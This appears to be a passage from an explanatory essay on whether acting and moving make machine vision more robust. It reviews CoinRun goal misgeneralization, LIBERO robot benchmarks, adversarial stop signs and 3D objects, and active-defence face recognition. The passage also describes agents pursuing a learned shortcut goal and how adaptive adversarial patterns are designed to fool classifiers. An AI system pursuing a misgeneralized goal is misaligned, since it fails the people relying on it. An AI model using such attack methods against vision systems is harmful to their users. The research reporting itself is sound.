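Even without an attacker, an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a similar test, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

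These agents saw images and chose their actions, but they still learned a shortcut, much like a classifier that uses grass to identify cows. Playing couldn't expose the shortcut because the agents couldn't move the coin away from the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, so the variety that helped came from the level designers rather than from the agents' own actions.

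### Robot arms and a moved camera

Tests of robots that use cameras are more relevant to machine vision. Most recent ones build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects on instruction. Vision-language-action models learn these tasks from demonstrations, and the best succeed more than 95% of the time under standard conditions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of the original tasks, including the lighting, the camera's viewpoint and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera or to the arm's starting position reduced success from 95% to below 30%. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test has 10,030 task variants, and its official rules allow models to train only on the standard demonstrations.

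The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two models from 2026. The results for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and those for w²VLA come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

| What changed | ABot-M0 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8 | 88.6 |
| Lighting | 94.9 | 87.0 |
| Background textures | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Sensor noise | 90.2 | 88.1 |
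| Wording of the instruction | 83.9 | 88.6 |
| Layout of the objects | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.7 | 9.8 |

ABot-M0 also dropped to 60.8% when the arm started in a different position. The categories aren't equally difficult, so small differences between them don't mean much. But both models performed well when the scene looked different and much less well when things in it or the camera were in different positions.

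The theory of learning by acting predicts almost the reverse, that movement should help most with changes in viewpoint and least with noise. A likely reason for the mismatch is that LIBERO's main camera stays still while the arm moves, so it can't show the model how the scene looks from elsewhere. The models also learned from recorded demonstrations, so their failures aren't evidence against learning by acting.

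A robot can also fail a task when it sees well. It may recognise a bowl from the new viewpoint but reach for the wrong place, because it learned how positions in the old picture correspond to movements of the arm. The w²VLA paper attributes the model's trouble with new layouts to a limited ability to adapt its movements. Asking the model where the bowl is, as well as having it reach, would help separate errors of seeing from errors of movement. These scores measure a loss of performance, not the robustness gap, because nobody had people steer the same arm through the same cameras.

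High scores on reworded instructions can be misleading too. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that models tended to ignore the instruction completely, so rewording it would not lower their scores. LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark from 2025, also changes the objects and tasks. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time fell to zero under some of its conditions. They kept making the same grasping movements when the target had been swapped for something else or the instruction was nonsense, which shows that much of their apparent skill was memorization of the training tasks.

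Later benchmarks increase the severity of each change in steps. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% with a small camera shift to 46% with a medium one and 29% with a large one. Blur reduced it from 67% to 47%, and typing errors in the instruction reduced it from 61% to 42.5%, while changes in brightness made almost no difference. Adding distracting objects seemed to help, raising success from 72% to 81.5%, so a more severe change isn't always harder for the model.

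*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks fixed and changes the robot's equipment, such as its camera mounting, table height or gripper pads. Across nine models, success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level of change and 50.9% at the highest. Training on altered pictures didn't help with faults that left the pictures unchanged. Varied training seems to protect a robot mainly against the kinds of change it includes, as one would expect from CoinRun.

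### Does a moving camera defeat a misleading picture?

A learner that can move might be harder to fool, even if it didn't learn to see by moving, because a sign altered to mislead a network from one position may look normal to it from another. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such signs therefore posed little threat to self-driving cars. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from half a metre and one and a half metres. The altered signs that best fooled a detector at half a metre were detected 45% as often as unaltered signs at that distance, but 96% as often at one and a half metres.

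The 96% overstates the detector's performance, because from the longer distance it found only 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. Distance also didn't always help. For one kind of alteration aimed at a classifier, the relative rate fell from 70% close up to 23% further away. Most importantly, the attacks were not adaptive, since nobody had designed the signs to work from several distances. The team recognised this and asked whether anyone could make an object that misled a network from most positions.

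Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered in the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They designed the surface of an object for many viewpoints and lighting conditions, then 3D-printed two examples in colour. A classifier recognised ordinary printed versions in every photograph. The table shows its answers for 100 photographs of each altered object, taken from many angles.

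| Object | Intended wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 ("rifle") | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 ("espresso") | 31 | 10 |

Lu, Sibai and Fabry had written with one other researcher that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples. By December 2017, their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* had reported altered objects that fooled two standard detectors and alterations that worked across sequences of frames, although the changes had to be large. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame made attacks on self-driving systems harder, but that careful attacks still succeeded.

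Merely seeing more views is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. If a robot walked round the turtle and took a vote among its views, "rifle" would win easily. But the classifier labelled each photograph separately, and a learner that combined its views, or could predict which view would be most informative, might do better.

### An agent that looks again

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built such a learner to recognise faces. It looks at a simulated face, turns the camera, and looks again, up to four times. One network combines each new view with the earlier ones, and another chooses the next movement to reduce uncertainty about whose face it is. The attacker puts patterned glasses on the face to make the system mistake one person for another (impersonation) or to stop it from recognising the person (dodging).

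With the defence in place, adaptive attacks, which took the camera's possible movements into account, succeeded at dodging 22.1% of the time and at impersonation 8.3% of the time, compared with 100% for both without it. The defence didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary faces. The researchers also built it up in steps, which shows what each part contributed against adaptive impersonation.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
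|---|---|
| One view, no defence | 98.0% |
| Random movements, results of the views pooled | 76.8% |
| Random movements, views combined by a trained network | 31.1% |
| Chosen movements, views combined by a trained network | 15.6% |
| The same, also trained on faces with random patches | 8.3% |

Moving at random and pooling the results held three simpler attacks to success rates of 4% to 8%, but it failed against the attack designed for changing viewpoints. The same thing happened with the stop signs and the turtle. Learning to combine the views brought the largest improvement, and choosing the movements halved the remaining attack success rate. In another test, the complete system did much worse when the researchers replaced its chosen movements with random ones.

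This is some of the best evidence that choosing what to look at can make vision more robust. The benefit comes from the views themselves, though, because a yoked copy that received the same sequence of pictures would give the same answers. The system's basic face recogniser was also a frozen static network, so the study supports moving while recognising faces, not learning to recognise them by acting, as an infant might. The useful action can come after training, as it did for the agent that learned from recordings how to experiment.

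Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, extended the method to as many as 16 looks and taught the agent to plan several movements ahead. Their strongest adaptive attacks on faces succeeded 14.4% of the time for dodging and 7.4% for impersonation, compared with 22.1% and 9.4% against the earlier version. In tests on simulated three-dimensional objects, ordinary attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, but an adaptive one succeeded 29% of the time. The same kind of attack succeeded 45% of the time against the best single-view defence.

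The real protection may well be weaker than these results suggest, partly because the same group designed the defence and the attacks in both papers. A result in the first paper is also a possible warning sign. An attack that followed the gradient through the whole process should have been the most informed, but it succeeded less often at dodging than one that only approximated the camera's behaviour (15.8% against 22.1%). Wu and colleagues suspect that the gradient had become too small or too large to be useful. If so, a better attack might find weaknesses that theirs missed, as happened with the defence that imitated the eye's small movements.

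The protection also depended on the size of the pattern. When the glasses covered 12% of the picture instead of 8%, the success rate of one dodging attack rose from 13.7% to 34.8%. In simulated street scenes with misleading billboards, moving restored only part of a detector's lost performance. The detector scored 46.6 without an attack, between 30.6 and 34.2 under attack, and about 39.4 under attack when it could move. None of these attacks was adaptive.

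The tests were harder than real life in one respect. The researchers regarded turning the camera to an angle that hid the misleading pattern as cheating, so they limited its movement around faces to prevent this. In real life, it would be sensible for a robot to move to such an angle. A thorough test would use real objects, let the robot move freely, and have an outside team design the attacks.

### Narrow worlds and no infancy

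Someone who favours training modelled on infancy could reply that these agents failed because they were trained in narrow environments. The runner learned one game, KataGo learned only Go, and the robot arms learned a few dozen tasks in front of a fixed camera. An infant, by contrast, spends years among varied objects and people, with several senses and a changing body.

Varied training has so far helped more with ordinary changes than with attacks. Varied training levels helped the agent in CoinRun, and robots trained in many homes did better in new ones. But KataGo was retrained repeatedly against many different attacks, and a new opponent still beat it.

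People are the main evidence that greater robustness is possible. Gleave told Filan that people don't seem to suffer much from adversarial examples. He suggested that evolution may have trained us against them, since prey animals have long used camouflage to fool predators. If he is right, people inherit part of their resistance.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. Attackers freeze a program and play against it millions of times, so it never learns from a defeat. Gleave said that someone who could erase his memory after each game of chess would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool several networks also made people err more often when shown for less than a tenth of a second. With more time, people can look again, which is roughly what the active defence does.

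To make the reply testable, its supporters would have to say which parts of infancy matter and how much harder they should make an agent to beat. A useful measure would be how much training a new opponent needs before it wins half its games. Researchers could give three kinds of camera-equipped player the same total practice: one kind in a single game, one in a hundred games introduced in stages, and one in the same hundred games shuffled. Suppose an opponent needs 20 million steps to beat the single-game player and 200 million to beat either of the others (these numbers are invented). Then practicing more games would have helped, but introducing them in stages would have made no difference. If the opponent instead needed 600 million steps to beat the staged player and 200 million to beat the shuffled one, the childhood-like order would have helped too. Researchers should test each player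 both with its learning switched off and while it is still learning, because people keep learning as they play.

Testing Gleave's suggestion about evolution requires a different comparison, between two outer searches of the kind that Dupoux and colleagues propose. One would select starting networks partly by how well they resist attack after a simulated childhood, and the other only by ordinary performance. If agents from the first search were much harder to fool after identical childhoods, the starting networks would explain the difference. If agents from both searches were equally easy to fool, this kind of selection would not have been enough. If both were hard to fool, the childhood would be the more likely cause.
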